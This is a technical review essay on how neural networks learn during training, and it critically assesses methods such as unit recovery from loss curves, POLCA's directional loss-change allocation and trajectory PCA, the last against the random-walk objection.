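The first experiment trained a small network on 64 independent tasks. Each task was to determine whether two particular bits in a string of 64 were different, and some tasks were much more common in training than others. The loss on each task dropped sharply, but at different times, and the transition in the weighted mean loss was 22.6 times broader than the median task's. The network tended to learn common tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and the time its loss dropped. In four further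 runs, with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77.

In their second experiment, each of 32 tasks combined two hidden values, one specific to the task and one that it shared with seven others. The answer was 0 if both values were 1, and otherwise 1. We can calculate the lowest possible loss at each stage of learning, in bits (1 bit is about 0.69 nats):

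- If the network knows neither value, the best it can do is to give the answer 1 a probability of 75%. The loss is 0.81 bits.
- If it knows one value, that value is 0 half the time, which settles the answer. Otherwise the answer is a coin flip, which costs 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits.
- If it knows both, the loss is 0.

Minniti and colleagues plotted one task whose loss followed this staircase. The network had learned the task's own value by step 750 and the shared value by step 12,550, and the loss stayed near 0.5 bits in between. Only the second drop reflects something that other tasks also use. A method that gives each task one date would probably use the second drop, because it is larger, and miss the first.

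This was a single run. Minniti and colleagues also point out that the levels of the staircase follow from the task, so observing them does not show that the network computes the two values separately.

### Units from a number-naming transformer

Minniti and colleagues then tried to recover units from a network whose internal structure they did not know. They trained a transformer with about 29,000 weights to convert digits into English, for example 346 into "three hundred forty six". Training ran for 5,000 steps, each using the same 300 numbers.

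Their method does not cluster losses. For each output word e and each interval t between checkpoints, they estimate how much training lowered the loss on that word by changing one layer's weights:

P(e, t) ≈ Λₜ · ⟨∇Lₑ, ∇L⟩

Here Lₑ is the loss on the word, L is the loss on the whole training set, and Λₜ is the sum of the learning rates over the interval. Both gradients are with respect to the layer's weights. Training moves the weights in the direction −∇L, so if the two gradients point in similar directions, the step also lowers Lₑ. Minniti and colleagues call P the priority. They then approximate it as a sum over units:

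P(e, t) ≈ Σ_q a_q(e) · ρ_q(t)

The value a_q(e) is 1 if word e uses unit q and 0 if it doesn't. The curve ρ_q(t), which cannot be negative, describes when the network learned the unit. Unlike in clustering, a word can use several units. In the invented example, two curves would describe tokens A to E exactly. Tokens A, B and E share a fall after checkpoint 2, and tokens C, D and E share a fall after checkpoint 4.

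The algorithm fits one unit at a time. It starts from a guessed curve, includes every word that reduces the squared error, replaces the curve with the average over the included words, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. It then subtracts the fitted unit and fits the next one to what remains. It stops when a new unit would explain less than 3% of the layer's original squared error.

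Fitting one unit at a time can go wrong even without noise. In the example, the best single unit is a curve with two falls of 2.4 nats, shared by all five tokens. It leaves less error than either true curve, so the algorithm would start by merging the two true curves.

The method gave 13 units for the number-naming transformer. The network learned three of them almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint and the others mostly between steps 250 and 1,500. Minniti and colleagues tested these units in several ways, with mixed results.

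On held-out words, the units explained between 45% and 53% of the squared priority, depending on the layer. A decomposition with the same number of components but no restriction on their values explained 75% to 79%. Part of the gap comes from updates that made a word's prediction worse. These account for about a fifth of all priority, and non-negative curves cannot represent them.

Minniti and colleagues also built a smaller network around the units and trained it to imitate the transformer at 200 checkpoints. Given the correct preceding words, it chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. But it got only 45.7% of complete number names right, compared with 70.3% for the transformer.

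To interpret the units, they described each one by at most two simple properties, such as "the previous word is *hundred*". They chose the descriptions on one set of numbers and tested them on another. The median F1 score was 0.70, where 1 means the unit is active in exactly the cases that fit the description and 0 means there is no overlap.

The average of the units' cumulative curves correlates at 0.991 with the transformer's improvement on held-out numbers. This is weak evidence for the individual units, because priority is an estimate of how much the loss falls. Removing the connections between units lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points in the imitation, not in the transformer. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that such interventions may not reflect the original network's mechanisms, and that other runs may yield different units.

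The researchers also raised the accuracy of a larger transformer from 84.9% to 94.7% by training it to match a model made of explicit units. Those units came from a program they had written by hand, so the improvement does not validate the recovered units.

### Learning dates in larger language models

Nobody has yet shown that such units can be recovered from a large language model, but per-token loss curves exist for larger models. Chang and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights five times and tracked 1 million tokens in context. Sudden rises and falls in a token's loss tended to recur in the other runs. After smoothing, a typical token's curve was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. They dated each token by when its smoothed loss first fell halfway from the level of random guessing to its minimum, and these dates had a correlation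 of 0.84 between runs. Some losses later rose again for long stretches, which a single date cannot show.

This consistency means that the dates are mostly not due to chance, but they need not reflect mechanisms, because simpler properties of the text also predict them. Chang and colleagues found that models learn frequent tokens earlier. Wang and colleagues found the same, and also that models learn tokens later if they need a longer context. On average, their models learned tokens in books, papers and general web text first and tokens in code last.

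The shape of the drop barely helps separate these groups. Wang and colleagues aligned the fitted drops by their midpoints and averaged them within each of seven kinds of text. Every average had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average, where 1 means an identical shape. Individual tokens may vary more than these averages, but if their shapes are this similar, a clustering algorithm can distinguish them by little except the date and size of each drop. Wang and colleagues have released a matrix of losses for 1 million tokens, so other researchers can test this without training a model.

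### When dates coincide

If two mechanisms form between the same two checkpoints, their tokens can have identical changes in loss, and no distance measure will separate them. Suppose A and B in the example complete repeated names, while F closes a bracket. All three are in one cluster once the rows are rescaled. More frequent checkpoints help only if the transitions do not overlap.

Overlap in when unrelated tasks are learned is probably common. Michaud and colleagues trained a network on 500 artificial tasks whose frequency was proportional to rank^−1.4. The number of steps needed to learn a task was roughly proportional to frequency^−0.81, and so to rank^1.13. The 101st task therefore takes only about 1.1% longer to learn than the 100th, although the two have different rules and little in common except that they are about equally rare.

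The loss on several tokens can fall at the same point in training without those tokens relying on the same mechanism. A cluster of technical terms, for example, may look coherent but have formed because its tokens are equally rare or need equally long contexts.

Tokens that rely on the same early mechanism may also have their main loss drops thousands of steps apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that a token becomes easy to predict only once the network has learned the last of the regularities needed to predict it, and that last regularity may differ between tokens.

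Changing the training data offers a partial test, because it can change when losses fall. In another experiment by Minniti and colleagues, composite tasks built on the answers to simpler ones. The network never learned a composite task before the simpler task it built on when the two kinds were about equally common, but it learned the composite task first in 73 of 96 cases when composite tasks were five times as common.

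To test whether a cluster of tokens relies on one mechanism, a researcher could retrain the model with more examples like half of the tokens in the cluster. If the whole cluster relies on one mechanism, the losses on the other half should fall earlier too. If the tokens were grouped only because they are equally rare, the losses on the other half should fall at about the same point in training as before. The test requires at least one new training run, so it is practical mainly for small models.

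## Does splitting the loss by direction of weight change reveal more?

A token that depends on several skills is hard to cluster by its loss, because its loss curve combines the effects of all of them. Kangaslahti and colleagues try to separate these effects with projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA). Training moves the weights in many directions at once, and the movement in each direction raises or lowers the loss on a given token. If the network learns a skill by moving its weights in one direction, movement in that direction should lower the loss at the same time for every token that needs the skill, whatever else those tokens depend on.

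### Dividing up a change in loss

POLCA adapts loss change allocation, which Lan, Liu and colleagues introduced in *LCA* (2019) to measure how much each weight contributes to learning. Over a small training step, the loss changes by approximately

Σⱼ gⱼ · Δθⱼ

Here gⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight j, and Δθⱼ is how far that weight moved. Each term is one weight's share of the change in loss. The share is zero if the weight doesn't move or the slope is zero. Shares are in nats, like the loss, and a negative share means the weight's movement lowered the loss.

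Lan and colleagues applied this method to small image classifiers. In a typical step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that had any effect lowered the loss, and the rest raised it. Different layers also tended to improve at the same time. In a three-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, improvement peaked in all three layers in the same step 9.4 times on average, compared with 0.4 times after the researchers randomly shifted each layer's record by up to two steps. Useful changes seem to involve weights in several layers at once, so a single weight is probably too small a unit to analyse.

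Kangaslahti and colleagues replace single weights with directions, which can combine millions of weights. They also work with the loss on each token x instead of the average loss. The share of direction b, a vector of length 1, is

⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b between two checkpoints. For example, suppose that the weights moved by 0.5 along direction 1 and by 0.2 along direction 2:

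| Token | Slopes along directions 1 and 2 | Share of direction 1 | Share of direction 2 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, 1 | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| B | −1, −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| C | −1, 2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The losses on A and B fall by the same amount, but movement along direction 2 raises the loss on A and lowers the loss on B. The loss on C doesn't change, because the large contributions from the two directions cancel.

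The formula assumes that the slope stays the same between checkpoints. If B's slope along direction 1 goes from −1 to −0.6, the average slope is about −0.8, and the share should be −0.4 instead of −0.5. POLCA accounts for this change with a second-order term, ½ · λ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩², where λ is the curvature of the token's loss along b. Computing λ for every token would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the curvature of the average loss by the change in the token's slope divided by the change in the slope of the average loss.

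### From shares to clusters

The whole method has five steps:

1. Choose the directions. At the first of a series of checkpoints, find the direction in which the average loss curves most, which is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At each later checkpoint, find the most curved direction at right angles to all those already chosen.
2. Compute the share of each direction in each token's loss change, for every interval between checkpoints.
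3. Add up the shares from the start of training. The result is one curve for each token and direction, called the projected loss.
4. Discard any direction along which the average projected loss rose over training, since the weights may only have oscillated there. For each remaining direction, discard the tokens whose own projected loss rose.
5. Cluster the remaining curves with HDBSCAN, separately for each direction. A token can therefore belong to several clusters.

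Kangaslahti and colleagues then look for what they call hidden breakthroughs. For each token in a cluster, they find the training step where the projected loss curve accelerates most, and they average these steps over the cluster. The cluster has a hidden breakthrough if this average falls after the ordinary loss curve flattens.

### Finding the carry in addition

*Loss in the Crowd* (2024), an early workshop version of the work, tested POLCA only on arithmetic. Arithmetic is also the main test in the full paper, because the researchers know which skill each token needs. They trained a transformer with about 9 million weights to add two three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on 1,250 test sums, whose four-digit answers gave 5,000 output tokens. In 348 + 127 = 0475, for example, the tens digit needs a carry because 8 + 7 is 15, but the hundreds digit doesn't.

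Clustering the raw losses mostly separated the digit positions, which the network learns at different times, and did not isolate carrying. The researchers compared methods by the share of a cluster's tokens that need a carry, using the best cluster from each method. They left out clusters whose carries were mostly to the thousands digit, where a carry just means that the answer starts with 1.

| What the researchers clustered | Carries in the best cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
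|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in raw loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation, for 50 single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA, first-order formula only | 94.8% | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with the checkpoints in shuffled order | 85.6% | 30.4% |

If the digits of the two numbers are random, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits need a carry. A cluster containing every tens and hundreds digit would therefore score about 47%, so the 51.4% for raw loss is barely better. The best POLCA cluster is much purer and also contains 73.6% of the carries, not counting the tokens that HDBSCAN set aside as outliers.

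The comparison still gives POLCA an advantage, because raw loss gave only two clusters to choose from, while POLCA gave a separate set for each of up to 50 directions. If each of 50 directions gave three clusters of 150 tokens, drawn at random from the tens and hundreds digits, the best of the 150 clusters would have about 58% carries. So picking the best cluster cannot explain the 97.3% carries in POLCA's top cluster, or the 94.6% and 90.3% in the next two. But a researcher who didn't already know about carrying would have no such score for picking these clusters out from the many others.

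Some of the sorting may also happen before clustering. The fourth step removes an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens for each direction. If learning to carry lowers the loss on digits that need a carry and raises it on digits that don't, this filter alone would separate many of them.

The test of loss change allocation was not very demanding either. It used only the 50 weights that were largest at the end of training, out of more than 9 million. The 79.2% score therefore reflects only a small part of that method, and other weights might have scored higher or lower.

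### Which part of the method finds the carry?

The random directions are the most informative entry in the table because they gave a cluster with 90.2% carries even though nobody chose them to represent a skill. This is probably because a token's slope along a random direction combines its slopes with respect to all the weights, so two tokens with similar gradients will have similar slopes along almost any direction. The carry cluster may therefore mainly show that tokens which need a carry have similar gradients. Michaud and colleagues used gradient similarity to cluster tokens without splitting the loss.

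Shuffling the checkpoints changes only the order in which the algorithm chooses its directions, but it lowered the score from 97.3% to 85.6%. This difference is larger than the one between POLCA and random directions, so I would not read much into differences of about ten points between sets of directions.

The choice of directions matters much more for the hidden breakthroughs. They appeared in 3.1% of clusters with random directions and in 30% or more with high-curvature directions. POLCA is therefore used to look for late changes in the directions where the loss has the highest curvature, whereas the LLC depends mainly on how many directions are flat.

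Networks may not learn in the most curved directions. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that the gradient soon lies mostly within a few of these directions, about as many as there are classes in the dataset, and suggested that learning may happen there. Kangaslahti and colleagues cite this work to support their choice. But in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), Zakarin and Singh trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and, at various points, restricted its updates to the most curved directions. The loss then stopped falling, except when they did this very early in training. When they instead removed those directions from the updates, the training loss usually ended up lower than in ordinary training, although training became unstable at high learning rates.

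Picturing the loss as a narrow valley with a gently sloping floor helps explain this. Random differences between batches keep pushing the weights up the steep sides, so the gradient points mostly across the valley, while lasting progress happens along the floor. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* likewise argues that the most curved directions have more effect on how sharply the loss curves than on reducing it.

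Kangaslahti and colleagues discard directions along which the average loss rose because of this problem. They also keep their directions fixed once chosen, while Zakarin and Singh kept updating theirs. Training could make steady progress along a direction that was steep at a different checkpoint. Still, these experiments weaken the original reason for expecting high curvature to identify skills.

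### How accurate are the shares?

Even over single training steps, the first-order formula can be badly wrong. Lan and colleagues added up its estimates over whole training runs, and the totals overstated the fall in loss by between 75% and about 4,250%, depending on the network and optimizer. The loss tends to curve upwards along the path, so the slope at the start of a step overestimates the improvement. They reduced the error to below 0.3% by also computing the gradient at the middle and end of each step, and dividing steps further where necessary.

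POLCA's intervals are longer, at 20 steps for addition and 200 for English text. Its models used a very low learning rate, which should reduce the error, and the second-order term should correct some of it. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that including this term makes little difference, but this doesn't show that the estimates are accurate either with or without the term. Its derivation assumes that the average loss and each token's loss curve most in the same directions. They consider this assumption unlikely to hold, and say that the term would be tiny if the assumption failed.

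### Grammar in Wikipedia text

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a transformer with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and discarded four along which the average loss rose. To describe the clusters, they used software to tag the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. They gave a cluster a simple label if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of its tokens at one of these four positions. At least one cluster received a label in 22 of the 26 remaining directions.

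Kangaslahti and colleagues then refined the labels by hand, using the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster. They describe one cluster as commas after a parenthetical phrase, another as the word "of", and another as punctuation after a noun phrase. Along one direction, the projected loss fell for a cluster of appositive phrases, such as "a type of diacritic" after "a diaeresis", while it rose for similar phrases that were not appositive, such as list items. At other times, it rose for the appositive phrases and fell for the others.

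Such mirror images are plausible because a change that makes one continuation more likely must make others less likely. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues) attributes an abrupt slowdown in language models' improvement early in training to "zero-sum learning", in which getting better on some examples makes a model worse on others.

The labels are weaker evidence than the carry scores, because nobody knows which skills the network should have learned. Labelling clusters by part of speech can reveal only grammatical patterns. The labels are also imprecise. For example, two of the three examples nearest the centre of the appositive cluster are subtitles after a colon. A cluster of commas or of the word "of" could form simply because the same token has similar gradients wherever it occurs. Comparing the labels with those of random groups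 of equally common tokens would show how much the clustering adds.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tuned their clustering settings on arithmetic and used similar ones for Wikipedia, scaled to the number of tokens. They also tried several ways of choosing directions and kept the one that did best on arithmetic. The 97.3% is therefore probably somewhat too high, and it is only weak evidence of how well the same settings work on text.

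### Does a hidden breakthrough change anything?

The dating formula assigns a date to every curve and, unless the sign of the loss is reversed, picks the point where a fall levels off. In the addition experiment, the loss curve was flat from about step 1,000, so a fall between steps 800 and 1,050 would count as hidden even though most of it happened before then. Averaging dates can also mislead. If half of a cluster is dated to step 200 and the other half to step 3,000, the average is 1,600, when nothing happened to either half. The 35.5% is best used to compare methods, not to count late events.

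A late fall in projected loss can be real but barely affect the output. In the Wikipedia model, the projected losses along the direction with the appositive cluster changed by about 0.1 nats, and a fall of that size multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.1. Larger changes can cancel each other out, as they do for token C.

For token C, the cancellation depends entirely on the choice of directions. Suppose we replace direction 1 with the direction in which the weights moved, and direction 2 with the one at right angles to it. C's slope along the new direction 1 is zero, and the weights didn't move along the new direction 2, so both shares are zero. The two opposing changes of 0.5 nats have disappeared, even though the network and its training are the same. A breakthrough along one direction may therefore reflect a real reorganisation that leaves the output unchanged, or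 it may result only from the choice of directions.

Minniti and colleagues, who cite this work, raise the related concern that a sudden improvement on a task cannot show whether the network acquired one reusable computation or several partial ones. Their method also splits changes in loss, but among shared units instead of fixed directions.

No other group seems to have repeated the POLCA experiments. The code is public, but anyone repeating them will have to resolve some inconsistencies in the paper. It gives the interval between measurements in the addition experiment as 20 steps in one place and 5 in another. For Wikipedia, it lists 30 directions computed 750 steps apart, which would take 22,500 steps, but training lasted only 14,000. The method also needs Hessians and closely spaced checkpoints, which make it hard to apply to large models.

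A more direct test would need no new training. Take the final addition model and undo only its movement along one direction b since a checkpoint θₛ from just before the supposed breakthrough:

θ′ = θ − ⟨b, θ − θₛ⟩ · b

If the model now fails on digits that need a carry but still gets the others right, its movement along b matters for carrying. If it still gets the carry digits right, the breakthrough was probably not important for them, however sharp it looks in the projected loss. Undoing equally large movements along random directions would provide a control.

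## What does principal-component analysis of a model's outputs show?

Principal-component analysis (PCA) summarises how thousands of outputs change together, whereas clustering and POLCA sort tokens into groups. Each checkpoint becomes a point whose coordinates are its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. PCA finds the few directions in which these points vary most, and plotting the checkpoints along these directions shows training as a curve. People call this method trajectory PCA or essential dynamics, a name borrowed from the study of moving molecules. If the curve turns, the model may have started to learn something new.

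### From outputs to a curve

The procedure is short:

1. Run every checkpoint on the same inputs and write its outputs in one row of a matrix.
2. Subtract the mean of each column, so that only changes over training remain.
3. Find the direction along which the rows vary most. This is the first principal component. The second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.
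4. Compute each checkpoint's position along each component, called its score.
5. Plot the scores against each other, or against the training step.

Suppose a model spends the first half of training on one skill, which moves 100 outputs at a steady rate, and the second half on an unrelated skill, which moves 100 other outputs at the same rate. The path of its outputs is then two straight lines of equal length that meet at a right angle. The first component runs from the start of the path to its end and accounts for 80% of the variance. The second component accounts for the other 20%. In this ideal case, the score on the second component rises until the exact point when the model switches skills, then falls back.

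Olsson and colleagues applied the method to transformers. They recorded each checkpoint's loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different passage. They analysed checkpoints from several models together so that all the paths shared the same axes. In models with more than one layer, the path pivoted abruptly while induction heads were forming. The path of the one-layer model, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such pivot.

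Olsson and colleagues had chosen the window by how fast in-context learning improved, so its agreement with the pivot is not circular. The one-layer model is a useful but imperfect comparison, because the deeper models probably had a large influence on the shared axes, and a model that turned in some other direction could look straight in this plot. Olsson and colleagues could not tell from the pivot alone what the models had learned, so they had to look at individual tokens, such as the repeated "Dursley".

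### Cusps, vertices and forms

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make the turns precise in the first version of *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, their paper on the five stages of a small language model. They used logits instead of losses, with one logit for each of 10,000 tokens, and kept three components. They smoothed the scores over time and plotted each pair of components, which gave three plane curves.

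At each point of a curve they drew the osculating circle, the circle that fits the curve best there. A tight bend has a small circle and a nearly straight stretch has a huge one. They looked for two features:

- At a cusp, the curve stops for a moment and can turn sharply.
- At a vertex, the osculating circle fits unusually well, so the curve behaves for a while as if it were in orbit around the circle's centre.

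The osculating circle at the vertex of the parabola y = 1 − x² has its centre at (0, ½). The squared distance from this centre to the point on the curve at x is ¼ + x⁴, so at x = 0.3 it is only about 0.008 greater than at the vertex.

Hoogland and colleagues call a point in the space of outputs a "form" if all three plots have a cusp or vertex at the same training step and the centres in the three plots are projections of that point. They picture a form as a crude rule that is easy to learn and works for some inputs. In this picture, training moves the model towards the rule until moving closer brings no further improvement. The model's distance from the rule then stays nearly constant while its outputs improve on other inputs. This would explain how a model can pass a milestone without a plateau in the loss.

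They found two forms in the language model, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, near two of the boundaries identified using the LLC. Each form is a list of 10,000 logits, so they could interpret it by looking at the tokens with the most extreme values.

In the form at step 7,000, many tokens with high values end a word, since the next token starts with a space, while many with low values come before a continuation of the same word. A model that moves towards this form ends words more often. Hoogland and colleagues paraphrase the form as a rule to keep words short. They also note that the first principal component has much the same content, so the form may add little to it.

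The form at step 17,700, which differs from the second principal component, has high values where the text repeats itself. In one example, the name "Europa", which the model splits into three tokens, recurs 56 tokens after its first appearance. Induction heads continue such repetitions, so the high values fit what the attention patterns show at that step. The lowest values are harder to interpret. The first five examples were each the symbol that software displays for an unreadable character.

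### A random walk also turns

The main objection is that PCA produces smooth, turning curves even from a random walk. Suppose the outputs take a step of length 1 in a random direction between each pair of consecutive checkpoints. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, these directions are almost exactly at right angles to one another. The positions after s and t steps share only their first min(s, t) steps, so their inner product is approximately min(s, t). PCA scores depend only on these inner products, so they are nearly the same whichever directions the walk takes.

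We can work out these scores. A component's scores uₜ have to satisfy, apart from a constant that comes from subtracting the mean,

Σₛ min(s, t) · uₛ = λuₜ

where λ is the component's variance, up to a common factor. Taking the second difference of both sides (the value at t + 1, minus twice the value at t, plus the value at t − 1) gives

−uₜ = λ(uₜ₊₁ − 2uₜ + uₜ₋₁)

Cosine waves solve this equation. With n steps, and after subtracting the mean, the waves that fit are uₜ = cos(πkt/n) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Substituting them gives

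λₖ = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n²/(π²k²)

The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 0.61 for the first component, 0.15 for the second and 0.07 for the third.

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derived this result and checked it on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The measured scores differed from the predicted waves by less than the width of the plotted lines. The result also holds when steps are more likely in some directions than others, as long as they average to zero and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

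Plotting one of these waves against another gives a Lissajous curve. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The parabola turns halfway through the walk. The third component reverses direction one third and two thirds of the way through.

| Path | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Language model of Hoogland and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
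| Their linear-regression model | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Two equal, unrelated skills | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

The shares of variation captured by the language model's principal components are no evidence of structure, because a random walk gives similar shares. Three components capture 78% of the variation in 10,000 logits, compared with 83% for a random walk.

If the shares of variance match those of a random walk, the model may be drifting aimlessly or steadily acquiring new mechanisms. The derivation of these shares assumes only that the steps are equally long and at right angles to each other, not that they are random. If a model learned a thousand unrelated skills one after another, and each moved the outputs by the same amount at right angles to the others, PCA would give the same waves and the same shares.

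Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, and applied PCA to its weights, not its outputs. The paths strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component had a larger share of the variance, as it would if a steady drift were added to the walk. Yet the network had learned to classify 71% of validation images correctly.

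Training differs from a plain random walk because the gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein model this as a random walk in a bowl. At first the walk spreads out as if the bowl were not there. Once the pull balances the noise, the walk stays at a fixed distance from the bottom, and the components' shares of the variance become more equal. If the bowl is steeper in some directions than others, the shallow directions eventually dominate the PCA because the walk can spread along them for longer. PCA of weights thus tends to pick out low-curvature directions, unlike POLCA, which uses high-curvature ones.

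Processes other than random walks also produce distorted versions of these waves if they have correlations over time. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, citing Maxwell Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations". Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, warn neuroscientists that a simple, intuitive picture from PCA can often mislead.

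Even a single real event can add a turn. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which all neurons respond with the same bell-shaped curve z(t), but each with a small time shift τᵢ:

aᵢ · z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ · z(t) + aᵢτᵢ · z′(t)

The last term adds a component that follows the slope of z, although there is only one signal. The same would happen if one new mechanism raised many logits along the same S-shaped curve but at slightly different times. One component would follow the S and another its slope, which rises and then falls. Plotting one against the other would give an arch whose top is in the middle of the transition. The turn would mark a real transition, but the model would not have learned one skill before it and another after it.

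### Do the forms survive the objection?

Hoogland and colleagues anticipate most of this. They treat Lissajous curves as the null hypothesis and say that a turning point alone doesn't show an important event. Elsewhere in the paper, they use a random walk, whose first component accounts for 61% of the variance, as a benchmark for their model's positional embedding. The embedding's first component accounts for 94.2%, so they infer that the embedding is close to a line, unlike a random walk.

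They argue that the forms are not just products of a random walk or of smoothing. Plotted against time, each component resembles a wave in only part of the run, so a plain random walk does not describe the whole path. A form also needs matching features in all three plots, which smoothing is unlikely to create. They also measured the squared distance from the unsmoothed outputs to each form over time and found a flat minimum around the time of the form.

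The shape of the components over time is a reasonable argument against a plain random walk, but that walk is too simple a comparison because models usually change faster early in training. Over 50,000 training steps, a walk with constant step length would turn at step 25,000 in the second component and at about 16,700 and 33,300 in the third. If the early steps are longer, these turns come earlier and the waves become uneven. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that their networks' paths over the whole of training looked like a random walk with exponentially shrinking steps. A fairer test would simulate walks with the language model's step lengths and count how often they seem to have forms.

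The requirement of matching features is less demanding in practice than it sounds, because the forms that Hoogland and colleagues report can only be approximate. Let hₖ be the squared difference between the path and the form along component k. The definition requires the first three derivatives of h₁ + h₂, h₁ + h₃ and h₂ + h₃ to be zero, which happens only if they are zero for each hₖ separately. The first derivative of hₖ is zero if the path has stopped along component k or is level with the form there. If it is level, the second derivative is zero only if the path has also stopped. An exact form therefore requires the path to stop along all three components at once, which Hoogland and colleagues report they do not see.

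The test for forms checked only the condition on the first derivative, that each score is at a turning point or equal to the form's coordinate. At step 7,000, for example, the first score is 109 and the form's coordinate is 99. But a pure random walk meets this condition exactly at its halfway point if we place the form at zero, because the first and third scores are zero there and the second is at a turning point. Two of the three plots also have a vertex there, with the centre at zero. The third plot is a straight line at that point, so the walk does not quite have a form.

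The flat minimum is not very distinctive either. Almost every point of a smooth curve in three dimensions has a best-fitting sphere, and the first three derivatives of the squared distance from the sphere's centre are zero at that point. The length of the flat stretch might be unusual, but judging this would again require a comparison with simulated walks.

So the better evidence for the form at step 17,700 is that it has high values on repeated text, which we would not expect from a random walk. But the researchers might not have recognised this pattern if they had not already known about induction heads.

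We can check any turning point by repeating the PCA on part of the run. A turn that is a random-walk artefact will move when the endpoints move. For example, the second component of a random walk with constant step size turns at step 25,000 in a run of 50,000 steps, but at step 15,000 if we keep only the first 30,000. A turn caused by a real event should stay near the same step, as long as the event is well inside the part we keep.

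### Sharp turns from sparse checkpoints

The spacing of checkpoints also affects how sharp a turn looks. Hoogland and colleagues saw a smooth vertex where Olsson and colleagues had seen a sharp point, and attribute the difference to having used more checkpoints. With 15 evenly spaced checkpoints, each interval covers about 7% of training. A smooth turn that takes 5% of training can fit inside one interval and then look like a corner. A sharp turn is therefore evidence of a sudden change only if several checkpoints fall within it.

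PCA gives every checkpoint the same weight, so if most of them come from early training, the components mainly describe early training. Carroll and colleagues tested this by repeating their analysis with different sets of checkpoints. Logarithmic spacing gave curves similar to those from their full set, which combined logarithmic and even spacing, but even spacing alone gave fairly different curves.

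### Models that approach a solution and then leave it

Comparing several models on the same axes gives stronger evidence, because the models serve as controls for each other. Carroll and colleagues trained 24 transformers that differed only in the variety of their training data. Each input is a list of up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a vector of eight numbers and y is the inner product of x with a hidden vector, called the "task", plus noise. The model predicts each y from x and the earlier pairs. For each model, the researchers drew the tasks from a fixed set of M, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768. For one further model, they drew a new task every time.

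There are two natural ways to estimate the task from the earlier pairs:

- The memorising solution takes a weighted average of the M known tasks. The weight of each task is proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the sum of its squared errors on the earlier pairs and σ² is the variance of the noise.
- The general solution is ridge regression, which estimates the task as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY, where X and Y contain the earlier pairs and I is the identity matrix. It does not use the list of tasks, so it also works for new ones.

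For any finite M, the memorising solution has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. Its advantage shrinks as M grows, because a large set of random tasks covers the space well.

Carroll and colleagues recorded every model's predictions at every checkpoint on 512 inputs for a task that all the models shared, then applied PCA to all 24 paths together. They then projected the two ideal solutions into the same plot. The first component mostly tracked the loss on the shared task. The second tracked the difference between the two ideal solutions, even though the PCA had not included them.

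The paths depended on M, the number of tasks. With few tasks, the model went straight to the memorising solution. With 16 to 128 tasks, it first curved towards ridge regression, then turned to the memorising solution. With 362 or more, it went to ridge regression and stayed there. The models with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two solutions.

Carroll and colleagues say that turning points in such a plot need independent support, which the loss on new tasks provides here. For the models with 16 to 128 tasks, this loss first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as the models specialised. It was lowest at about step 2,600 for the model with 16 tasks and about step 14,700 for the one with 128. These minima coincide with the turning points of the second component.

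The two components account for only 27.5% of the variance, so two points that are close together in the plot may be far apart in the full space of outputs. The researchers therefore also measured, without PCA, how far the models' predictions were from the two solutions. These distances confirm which models ended up near the memorising solution and which came near ridge regression during training.

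The 27.5% is still more than chance would give. If the 24 models had moved like independent random walks of equal size, each component could contain at most one walk's share of the variance, so two components could contain at most about 9%. The models must have moved in common directions, which is unsurprising because they started from the same weights and all learned one shared task along with others.

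Carroll and colleagues explain the detour by the Bayesian trade-off between loss and LLC, which favours simpler solutions at first. As expected, the estimated LLC of the models that memorise rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the value of M where the detours began. But the theory also predicts that every model with a finite M will eventually leave ridge regression, and those with 362 or more tasks did not do so in 150,000 steps. It is an open question whether they would with longer training.

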